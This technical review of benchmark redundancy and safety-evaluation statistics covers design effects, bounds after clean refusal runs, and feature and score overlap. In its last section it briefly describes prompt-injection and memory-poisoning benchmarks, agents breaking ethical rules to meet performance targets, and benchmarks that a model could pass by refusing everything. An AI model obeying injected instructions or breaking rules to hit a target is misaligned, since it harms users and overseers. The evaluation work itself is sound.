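Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, use embeddings to shrink benchmarks. They go through the items in order and discard an item if its text similarity to an earlier item, or the correlation between models' results on the two, exceeds a set threshold.

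This rule can discard too much. Suppose item B resembles both A and C, but A and C are not alike. The published formula compares each item with all earlier items, including discarded ones. It therefore removes B for resembling A and then C for resembling B, leaving nothing like C in the benchmark. Comparing each item only with those already kept would avoid the problem.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, searched for exact copies in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, many of which have subtasks. They counted two subtasks as overlapping if they shared at least five inputs of 20 or more characters and those inputs made up at least 10% of the smaller subtask. They found 178 overlapping pairs among the 10,033 that either met this definition or shared nothing.

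They then checked whether the task descriptions alone would have revealed the overlap. They ranked the pairs by similarity and calculated average precision, which would be 1 if all the overlapping pairs came first and about 0.02 if the order were random. Embeddings scored 0.15, while matching strings of three to five characters scored 0.28. Embeddings did better at linking 23 newer reasoning tasks to the older tasks they were based on, scoring 0.54 against 0.42 for character matching. Embeddings are therefore more useful for finding related ideas and character matching for finding reused text, but neither is a good substitute for comparing the items themselves.

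Shared items can be easy to miss when benchmarks have different names. MMStar, a test of image understanding, took 345 of its 1,500 items from MathVista. Lin and Lin point out that both benchmarks count towards the eight-benchmark average on the OpenVLM Leaderboard, so a question that appears in both counts twice.

Questions with different wording can also pose the same problem. *Qwen-Scope* gives the example of two school mathematics questions, one asking what percentage of a girl's spools of thread are blue and the other what percentage of another girl's socks are red. Both require adding a few numbers and calculating a percentage.

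Conversely, nearly identical texts sometimes get different results. Jiang and colleagues studied 1,000 questions from BabiQA that test simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The questions formed three groups according to which animal was the correct answer. Some models may have been choosing animals that people commonly fear, such as wolves, instead of following the stated rules. Comparing the questions' wording would probably have marked them as near-duplicates and missed this flaw.

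### The Vendi score

A similarity threshold finds pairs but doesn't measure the diversity of a whole collection. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an effective number of distinct items for this purpose. The user chooses a measure of similarity that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones, and fills a table *K* with the similarity of every pair. The Vendi score is

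exp(−Σ *λ* ln *λ*)

where the *λ* are the eigenvalues of *K* divided by the number of items. This is Roy and Vetterli's entropy-based effective rank, applied to similarities between items instead of correlations between scores.

Suppose a test has three items, two of them identical and the third completely different.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
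| Item 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 2, 1 and 0. Dividing by three gives 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The entropy is −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3), or 0.637, and *e* to this power is 1.89.

The copy lowers the Vendi score below 2, as it did the participation ratio, because two-thirds of the test is now the same question. A low Vendi score can therefore mean either that a collection has few kinds of item or that one kind dominates it.

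*Vendi Information Gain* (2025) generalizes the score with an adjustable order, which sets how much weight the large eigenvalues get. Order 1 is the standard score. Order 2 is the participation ratio, which is 1.8 for these three items. Order 0 counts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives exactly 2, but it would count a copy with one changed word as a full third item. The standard score changes more gradually, and would be 2.16 if items 1 and 2 had a similarity of 0.9 instead of 1.

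The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity measure. Embedding models often give unrelated texts a similarity well above 0. If every pair among 100 unrelated questions had a similarity of 0.5, the score would be only 19. Evaluators can compare the scores of two benchmarks of similar size if they use the same embedding model for both, but neither score is a count of skills.

The average dissimilarity between pairs is a simpler measure than the Vendi score, but Friedman and Dieng note that it becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large collection is split evenly among 20 unrelated topics instead of 10, its average dissimilarity rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, while its Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20.

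In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 such measures. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread among topics, or how different the topics were. They then tested how well each measure ranked five collections by diversity. Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several others on all three aspects. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, had 0.88. Results for individual measures changed with the embedding model, and an embedding model designed to capture writing style could not detect differences in topic.

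These results show that a good measure can track the variety of topics in a collection. That may not be enough for an evaluation suite, because the 14 topics of MMLU-Pro reveal little about how models differ.

### Comparing what happens inside a model

Another approach is to compare how a single model processes the tasks. Task2Vec, a method developed for image recognition, starts with a trained network and retrains only its last layer for each task. It then estimates how much a small change in each of the network's other weights would affect its predictions. The list of these sensitivities is the task's embedding, and two tasks are close if they depend on the same parts of the network.

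*Qwen-Scope* compares tasks by the internal features they activate. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe a language model's internal activity with a few features from a large dictionary. A feature may correspond to a recognisable concept, such as text in classical Chinese. For each question, the researchers record which features are active at the last token, the final piece of text the model reads. A benchmark's footprint is the set of features that at least one of its questions activates.

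A benchmark is redundant by this measure if a few questions cover most of its footprint and the footprint is small for the number of questions. The formula is

feature redundancy = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)/*F*

where *n* is the number of questions, *F* is the number of features in the footprint, and *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the average shares of the footprint that one random question covers, then two, and so on up to all of them.

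If three questions activate two features each, and two of the questions activate the same pair, the footprint has four features. One question covers half of the footprint, two cover 5/6 on average, and three cover all of it, so the redundancy is (1/2 + 5/6 + 1)/4, or 0.58. If the three questions shared no features, the footprint would have six features and the redundancy would be (1/3 + 2/3 + 1)/6, or 0.33.

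The researchers compared this with a redundancy measure based on scores, which averages how well random subsets of every size reproduce the full benchmark's ranking of models. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. The feature measure requires running one model over the questions, but not grading any answers.

Part of this agreement may come from the size of the benchmarks, because adding more questions of the same kind raises both measures. Size can't be the whole explanation. GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics questions) was more redundant on both measures than MMLU-Redux (3,000 questions), and SuperGPQA had fairly low redundancy despite having 26,529 questions. But comparing benchmarks cut to equal size would be more convincing. The rankings also came from 26 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different stages of training and trained on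 different mixtures of data. The agreement could be weaker for finished models from many developers.

The figure of 0.85 concerns redundancy within each benchmark. To measure overlap between two benchmarks, *Qwen-Scope* calculates the share of one benchmark's features that also appear in the other. MATH covers 63% of GSM8K's features, but GSM8K covers only 10% of MATH's, so MATH has about six times as many features.

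Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the similarity of model scores had a correlation of 0.68 with feature overlap, which is the number of shared features divided by the size of the smaller footprint. Controlling for general ability, as measured by MMLU, raised the correlation to 0.755, which leaves over 40% of the variance unexplained. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but 37% of GSM8K's features don't appear in MATH's footprint, and an evaluator who dropped GSM8K would no longer notice a model that fails at simple word problems.

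*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) combines models' internal information with their scores. For each benchmark, it identifies words in ordinary text that models predict more easily if they do well on that benchmark. Two benchmarks overlap if the same models predict both sets of words well or badly. Across 89 benchmarks, this method separated them more clearly than question similarity, which stayed in a narrow middle range, or score correlations, which were uniformly high and partly reflected question format. Coding overlapped least with other skills.

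However, they had only 32 models and chose from about 17 million candidate words after a first screening. With so many candidates, some will match a benchmark's scores by chance, so the method needs testing on models that weren't used to choose the words.

### Does similar content lead to similar rankings?

Two studies of text similarity got very different results. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, compared 23 cybersecurity tasks by averaging the embeddings of each task's questions. Across the 253 pairs, text similarity correlated at 0.52 with agreement between model rankings. Lin and Lin embedded descriptions of BIG-bench tasks and found a correlation of 0.02 across 8,099 pairs, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.10.

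Several differences between the studies could explain this. Full questions contain more information than short descriptions. The cybersecurity tasks also include close relatives from different benchmarks, whereas most pairs of BIG-bench tasks are probably unrelated, and small differences in similarity between unrelated tasks may mean nothing. Finally, the BIG-bench scores came from 30 older model configurations, and an overall ranking of them built from most of the tasks correlated at only about 0.23 with their rankings on the others. This suggests the scores were too noisy for any content measure to predict well.

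The cybersecurity benchmarks CTI-Bench and AthenaBench contain similar questions but rank models differently. Both test whether models can rate the severity of software flaws and identify who carried out an attack, yet Kendall's tau between their rankings of the same ten models was only 0.29 for severity and 0.24 for attribution. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to scoring rules. For example, CTI-Bench can give credit for naming a related group of attackers, while AthenaBench marks each answer right or wrong. Comparing the text of the questions can't detect this difference, because the text doesn't include the scoring rules.

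### Choosing between content and scores

Content measures are the natural choice while a benchmark is still being written. They can find reworded copies, including repeated prompts in a safety set, and show which topics are missing. They also help when few models have scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found high correlations between seemingly unrelated benchmarks when only a few leading models had scores on both, and they attribute these correlations to the sample rather than any meaningful relationship. If two such benchmarks share little content, an evaluator has good reason to wait for more scores before dropping either.

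Scores can't reveal a difference between tasks that no tested model yet shows. Shi and colleagues had to leave 731 of their 6,627 agent tasks out of the task-level analysis because all 16 systems got the same score on each one, which makes a correlation impossible to calculate. Such tasks may be trivial, broken or beyond current systems. Reading them or comparing their content could still identify those that cover something new.

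Score measures are better for deciding which tests to keep for ranking today's models. They reflect everything that affects a result, including the reasoning a task requires and how evaluators grade it. They would also have shown that the seven libraries in BigCodeBench add little variety.

It is safest to use both measures when removing items. Wang and colleagues discard an item if either measure exceeds its threshold, but requiring both to exceed their thresholds would keep more of the benchmark. If two items have similar text but different results, the evaluator should look for a grading problem or a shortcut like the one in BabiQA. When the text differs but the results are similar, it is safer to keep both items, because the agreement may not last as training methods change.

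## How many independent trials does a safety test contain?

A model's refusal of 520 harmful requests is weaker evidence of safety if many of the requests are variants of each other. For example, if ten prompts ask for help with the same fraud in slightly different words, a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the other nine, so those nine refusals add less evidence than refusals of unrelated requests would. Failures also cluster, because a gap in safety training that lets one variant through will often let several through.

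### The design effect

Survey statisticians met this problem when they interviewed several people from the same household or village. They measure similarity within groups by the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of total variance in results that comes from differences between groups. For item families, ρ is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if all items in a family always get the same result.

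The average of *m* independent items, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/*m*. If the items belong to one family, every pair also has a covariance of ρσ², and adding these covariances multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

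Suppose a safety test has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, with a within-family correlation of ρ = 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the effective sample size is 520/3.7, or about 140.

Writing more variants of the same requests would barely help, because a family's effective size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Doubling every family to 20 prompts would raise the effective sample size only from 140 to 155, while doubling the number of families would raise it to 281.

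Repeated answers to one prompt also tend to be alike, so they count as fewer independent trials. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times, giving 2,400 answers. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the effective sample size was 407. Repeated judgments can be even more alike. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models rated each item ten times, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

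### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails a proportion *p* of all requests of a certain kind, the chance that it passes *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 520 independent prompts, the bound is 0.57%. With the effective sample size of 140, the same formula gives 2.1%, almost four times as high. If the ten prompts in each family were exact equivalents, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

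The 2.1% figure is a rough estimate. The design effect corrects the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures, which can differ between two sets of prompts with the same variance. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model.

A beta-binomial model gives each family its own failure rate. The rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose average is the overall failure rate *p* and whose spread depends on ρ. With *s* = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that a family of *m* items contains no failure is

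[*s*(1 − *p*)/*s*] × [(*s*(1 − *p*) + 1)/(*s* + 1)] × … × [(*s*(1 − *p*) + *m* − 1)/(*s* + *m* − 1)]

In the example, *s* is 2.33. If the overall failure rate is 1.3%, a family of ten prompts has a 0.944 probability of producing no failures, and the probability that all 52 families produce none is 0.944⁵², or 5%. The upper bound is therefore about 1.3%, between the naive 0.6% and the rough 2.1%. Ten related prompts are equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones for estimating an average, but to about 4.3 for catching a rare failure, because the test registers a failure if any prompt in the family fails.

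The answer also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the least favourable pattern with the same correlation, about 6% of families fail 31% of the time and the rest never fail, which gives a bound of 1.8%. The effective-size shortcut is therefore too pessimistic in this example, whatever the pattern.

A bigger difficulty is that ρ can't be estimated from a clean run, because when every result is a pass, there is no variance to divide between families and items. Under the beta-binomial model, the bound for these 52 families would be 0.8% if ρ were 0.1 and 2.4% if it were 0.6. An evaluator has to estimate ρ from earlier models that sometimes failed, or report the bound for several plausible values.

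### Eight safety suites at three harm rates

In a paper released in July 2026, Kaur calculates what eight widely used suites could establish if a model passed every item, using only the sizes of the suites. They include AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests, HarmBench, with 400, and StrongREJECT, with 313. Two of the eight don't measure harmful output. XSTest checks whether a model wrongly refuses any of 250 safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, which Kaur counts at the 2,100 questions of its Chinese subset.

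The table shows how often a model with a given harm rate would produce a clean result. The columns for independent prompts come from Kaur. The columns for families apply the beta-binomial model to families of ten prompts with ρ = 0.3. These values are illustrative and were not measured from any suite.

| True harm rate | 250 independent | 250 in families | 520 independent | 520 in families | 2,100 independent | 2,100 in families |
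|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 34% | 0.5% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 78% | 90% | 59% | 80% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 81% | 91% |

Kaur calculates that if a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test needs 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful responses below 5%. Seven of the eight suites are at least that large. If the prompts come in families of ten related prompts, the same standard requires 700, and a set the size of AdvBench would be too small.

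Current suites are too small to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, even if all their prompts were independent. Meeting the 5% standard at that rate takes about 3,000 independent prompts, or 6,930 if they come in families. At 0.01%, it takes almost 30,000, or about 69,000 in families, so a clean result on any of the eight suites provides almost no evidence that the rate is below 0.01%. All these limits apply only to requests like those in the test set, not to kinds of attack it leaves out.

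Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift the odds from a given harm rate towards half that rate. With 520 independent prompts, the odds shift by a factor of 14 for 1% versus 0.5%, but only 1.3 for 0.1% versus 0.05%. Grouping the prompts into families as above would reduce these factors to about 3 and 1.1.

Comparing two models takes more data than certifying one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 independent prompts per model, according to Kaur, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. AdvBench would detect this difference only 23% of the time.

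Any such calculation needs a clear definition of a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 document describing the model and its tests. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640. It reported four prompts for which a response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. Users receive individual responses, though, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate the rate per response. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were affected, so the responses were clearly not independent.

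By Kaur's definition, a human expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last, has carried out one trial. A second trial would require starting over, either with a different person or without using anything from the first.

### Duplicates in sets of harmful requests

The 520 prompts in the worked example come from AdvBench, and many are near-copies of one another. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of them, about 5%, ask for bomb-making instructions. They attribute such repetition to the use of a language model to write the prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of AdvBench's prompts are near-identical to another in the set, at a text similarity of 0.95.

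The two counts suggest that the independence assumption is wrong for this set and that its families differ greatly in size. Neither count gives ρ, because text similarity doesn't show how often a model treats two prompts alike.

When families differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* uses the average family size for *m*, following older survey practice. This can badly overstate the effective sample size if one family is much larger than the rest. Suppose the 24 bomb prompts were the only family in AdvBench, again with ρ = 0.3, and the other 496 prompts were unrelated. The average family size would be 1.05, which gives an effective sample size of 513. The correct value for *m* is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of items, which is 2.06 here and gives an effective sample size of 394.

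Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT partly to avoid repetition. They checked that its 313 prompts were distinct and included at least 50 in each of six categories of harm. If the prompts are independent and a model fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.95%. This is lower than the 1.3% from 520 prompts in families of ten, with 40% fewer prompts. But distinct prompts can still produce correlated results, for instance if a model applies one learned rule to every request that mentions a weapon.

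### Clustered standard errors

When a model fails some items, the results themselves show how strongly families go together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that needs no separate estimate of ρ. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds a term for pairs of items in the same family:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

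Here *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items *i* and *j* within a family. If the two items' scores tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products tend to be positive and the standard error grows. For example, suppose a test has 100 questions in 50 pairs, and a model scores 50% overall but always gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong. The ordinary standard error is 5 percentage points, while the clustered one is 7.1, the same as for 50 independent questions.

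Miller applied both formulas to three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains the same math problems in several languages. The last column of the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
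| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is less precise. MGSM has ten versions of each problem, so its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. The worked example's value of 0.3 is therefore realistic for close variants of one problem, though the value could differ for harmful requests.

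Clustering adds less uncertainty to a comparison between two models tested on the same items. If a family of related items is hard for both models, its difficulty largely cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's scores from the other's. Miller recommends calculating the clustered standard error from these differences. Applying the design effect for a single model's scores to the difference could greatly overstate its error.

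### When there are few families

Clustered standard errors rely on having many families. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, in which each family had its own success rate. Intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors contained the true success rate less often than their stated confidence level. When a model gets a perfect score, every item equals the average, so every term in the formula is zero and the interval has no width. A safety evaluator who used this method after a run with no failures would report a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

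Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model. It starts with a broad range of possible success rates and correlations, then gives more weight to those that fit the results. Of the methods they tried, only this one had the right coverage at every sample size. It had some advantage in the simulation, because the simulated data came from the same model that it assumes.

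*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a similar problem in real results. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics questions into templates and fills each one with many names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on it and repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, some from 100 templates and others from fewer. The last column below comes from resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors.

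| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage after resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With ten templates, the ordinary confidence interval misses the true score about half the time. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74, much higher than in MGSM, partly because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removed most of the random variation.

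Tasks from the same code repository in SWE-bench Verified were far less alike, with a typical ρ of 0.03. Even so, resampling failed when Qiu drew 40 tasks from only two repositories, with coverage of 53%. Coverage was zero with one repository because there was nothing to resample.

Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from other data and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated designs. For SWE-bench, using the published results of three earlier agents worked nearly as well as using ten. Safety evaluators could do the same with older models that failed more often. But ρ varied among the SWE-bench agents, from 0.007 to 0.073 for most of them, so an older model's value may not fit a new one.

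Evaluators also have to decide which groupings count as families. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of competition problems, into 35 cells by subject and level. Treating the cells as families gave a ρ of 0.40 and seemed to explain why scores varied so much from draw to draw, but the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix of cells. A grouping adds uncertainty only if the test could have drawn different groups. If a safety team decides in advance to test six categories of harm, those categories are a fixed part of the design. The wordings it chooses within each category are a sample from many possible ones, so the wordings are the families that add uncertainty.

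### How METR weights task families

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, corrects for task families in its best-known estimate, a model's 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. As of March 2026, the estimate was based on about 230 tasks in some 80 families of one to 20 tasks each (METR, 2026).

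Each task gets a weight of 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 has a total weight of 4, compared with 1 for a task that stands alone. Without weights, the family would count 16 times as much as the single task, and if all families had equal weight, it would count the same. The compromise is close to what the design effect would suggest. A family of 16 has an effective size of 4 if ρ is 0.2, and a family of four has an effective size of 2 if ρ is one-third.

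Weights prevent large families from dominating the estimate. To measure the estimate's uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws a random set of families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the time horizon each time. The confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Dropping the weights changes the estimates by less than 10%, so resampling families is probably the more important part of the correction.

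More demanding claims require far more tasks, and those tasks must be varied. In a post about the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. This is close to the 299 independent prompts that Kaur's calculation requires for a harm rate of 1%. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks can be broken or wrongly scored, because otherwise even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%.

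## Does passing many stress tests show general robustness?

Passing many stress tests shows general robustness only if the tests stress a system in different ways. An image classifier that copes with four kinds of blur may have learned a single skill, and may still fail when something covers part of the picture. The clearest evidence comes from 2021 experiments on image classifiers, which measured whether training on one kind of image damage helps with another. For AI agents, most of the evidence consists of correlations between test scores across finished models. Scores on different safety tests often disagree, partly because the tests measure different behaviour and partly because of noise and scoring rules.

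### Training on one corruption, testing on another

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur or fog, that leaves its subject recognisable. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a way to measure how far two corruptions test the same thing. They train three copies of one network with identical settings. The first is trained only on clean images, the second also on images with one of the corruptions, and the third also on images with the other. They then test all three on clean images and on images with each corruption.

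A network's robustness to a corruption is its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Training on corruption 1 may also raise robustness to corruption 2, and the score expresses this gain as a fraction of the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. The overlapping score averages the fractions for the two directions, and is 0 if the average is negative:

overlap = max{0, ½ × [(gain on 2 from training on 1)/(gain on 2 from training on 2) + (gain on 1 from training on 2)/(gain on 1 from training on 1)]}

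The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Training images | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise | Accuracy, blur | Robustness to noise | Robustness to blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 80% | 40% | 48% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Clean and noisy | 80% | 72% | 56% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Clean and blurred | 80% | 56% | 72% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Training on noise raises robustness to blur by 0.10, a third of the 0.30 that comes from training on blur. Training on blur raises robustness to noise by 0.20, half of the 0.40 that comes from training on noise. The overlap between the two corruptions is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, or about 0.42. Two identical corruptions would have an overlap of 1.

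The three copies differ only in their training images, so the overlap can't come from differences in size or general ability, as it can in a table of scores from finished models. But the score sets negative averages to 0, so it doesn't show when training on one corruption makes a network worse at another. It is also unreliable for corruptions that the clean-trained network already handles well. If training on a corruption improves robustness to it by only 0.02, an accidental difference of 0.01 between two training runs looks like an overlap of one half in that direction.

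### Gains inside ImageNet-C, losses outside it

ImageNet-C is a widely used set of 15 image corruptions. Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap between every pair, using two network designs that gave very similar results. Corruptions that damage fine texture, including noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, overlapped with each other, and the three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. An average over all 15 therefore gives more weight to texture damage than to, say, changes in brightness.

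They then compared how four published methods for making classifiers robust performed on the eight corruptions that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and on the other seven. They also searched for corruptions that had no overlap with any of the 15, and found two. "Border" paints the edges of an image a single shade, and "obstruction" does the same to a square inside it. The table gives each network's error relative to AlexNet's, an older network whose error counts as 100, so lower is better.

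| Network | Eight most-overlapping | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT cut the error by 21 points on the eight overlapping corruptions but by only 5 on the other seven, which overlap less. Its average gain over all 15 is 13.5 points, almost three times its gain on those seven. The standard network's error was slightly higher on the first group, but this explains little of the difference, since ANT removed 26% of the error on that group and only 7% on the other.

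ANT did worse than the standard network on border and obstruction, two corruptions outside ImageNet-C. DeepAugment had the lowest error on both parts of ImageNet-C but the highest on both of these corruptions. AugMix did no worse than the standard network on either corruption, so a good ImageNet-C score does not imply a weakness elsewhere. Border and obstruction are also an extreme case, because the researchers picked them for having no overlap with ImageNet-C.

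### Do varied corruptions predict real-world failures?

A follow-up by the same team, *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021), used overlap to design better benchmarks. The researchers sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlapping scores. Most categories were easy to interpret, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 classifiers lost on each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same category and 0.10 between corruptions in different ones.

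They then built thousands of small benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from a set number of categories. They correlated the classifiers' accuracy losses on each benchmark with their losses on five collections of naturally different images, including sketches, artworks and objects photographed from unusual angles.

| Benchmark | Average correlation with losses on natural images |
|---|---|
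| 6 corruptions from 2 categories | 0.67 |
| 6 corruptions from 3 categories | 0.69 |
| 6 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.72 |
| 12 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.74 |
| 18 corruptions from 6 categories | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-C (15 corruptions) | 0.70 |

Six corruptions from six categories predicted the natural losses about as well as ImageNet-C's 15. The differences were small for a sample of 21 classifiers, except on ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet. ImageNet-C predicted losses on that set clearly better than the six corruptions did (0.86 against 0.75). Even the best benchmarks in the table shared only a little over half of their variance with the natural losses.

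These studies are dated, and their numbers don't apply to language models, but their method could. An evaluator could train each copy of a language model on a different kind of disturbance, such as typos, reworded requests or faulty tool outputs, then test it on the other kinds.

### Forty benchmarks for agent safety

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts 40 benchmarks by the risks they mainly test. Nine concern risks from several agents interacting, seven concern attacks on an agent's memory, and six concern loss of human control.

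Li and colleagues argue that these counts overstate how thoroughly the field has examined each risk, because benchmarks for the same risk often share a design. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and give agents a fixed set of tools. The six memory benchmarks all plant malicious content and check whether the agent then takes a particular harmful action. None tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent loses a safety instruction because its software summarises a long history to save space. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 don't measure whether the agent still does useful work, so a model could pass them by refusing everything.

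Robustness has the weakest coverage. Seven of the 40 benchmarks address it, but none focuses mainly on it. None systematically tests whether an agent behaves the same way when a user rewords a request, or whether one early mistake leads to others. An agent could therefore pass all 40 and still have either problem.

This analysis shows what the benchmarks leave out, but not how much their results overlap. Two sandboxed benchmarks may still rank models differently. The categories also depend on one author's judgement. The author used language models to flag possible mistakes but had no second human coder.

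### Comparing 12 models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues collected results for 12 models on four benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks agree. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks at a user's request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for six of the models.

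| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4 | 50 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92 | 42 | 16 |

They summarised the agreement with Kendall's *W*, which compares several rankings at once. Each benchmark ranks the 11 models that have complete results, and each model's four ranks are then summed. If the benchmarks agreed perfectly, these totals would run from 4 to 44. If the rankings cancelled out, every total would be 24. *W* is the spread of the actual totals as a share of the largest possible spread:

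*W* = 12*S*/(*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

Here *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average, *m* is the number of benchmarks and *n* is the number of models. Li and colleagues found a *W* of 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the rankings were no more alike than random ones.

*W* is easier to interpret when converted to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of benchmarks. Without ties, this is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), or (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3 = −0.20. Four unrelated rankings have an average *W* of 0.25, so 0.10 suggests the rankings are slightly opposed, though it is well within the range of chance. Recalculating *W* from the rounded scores gives 0.15, or 0.19 with the usual correction for ties, which doesn't change the conclusion.

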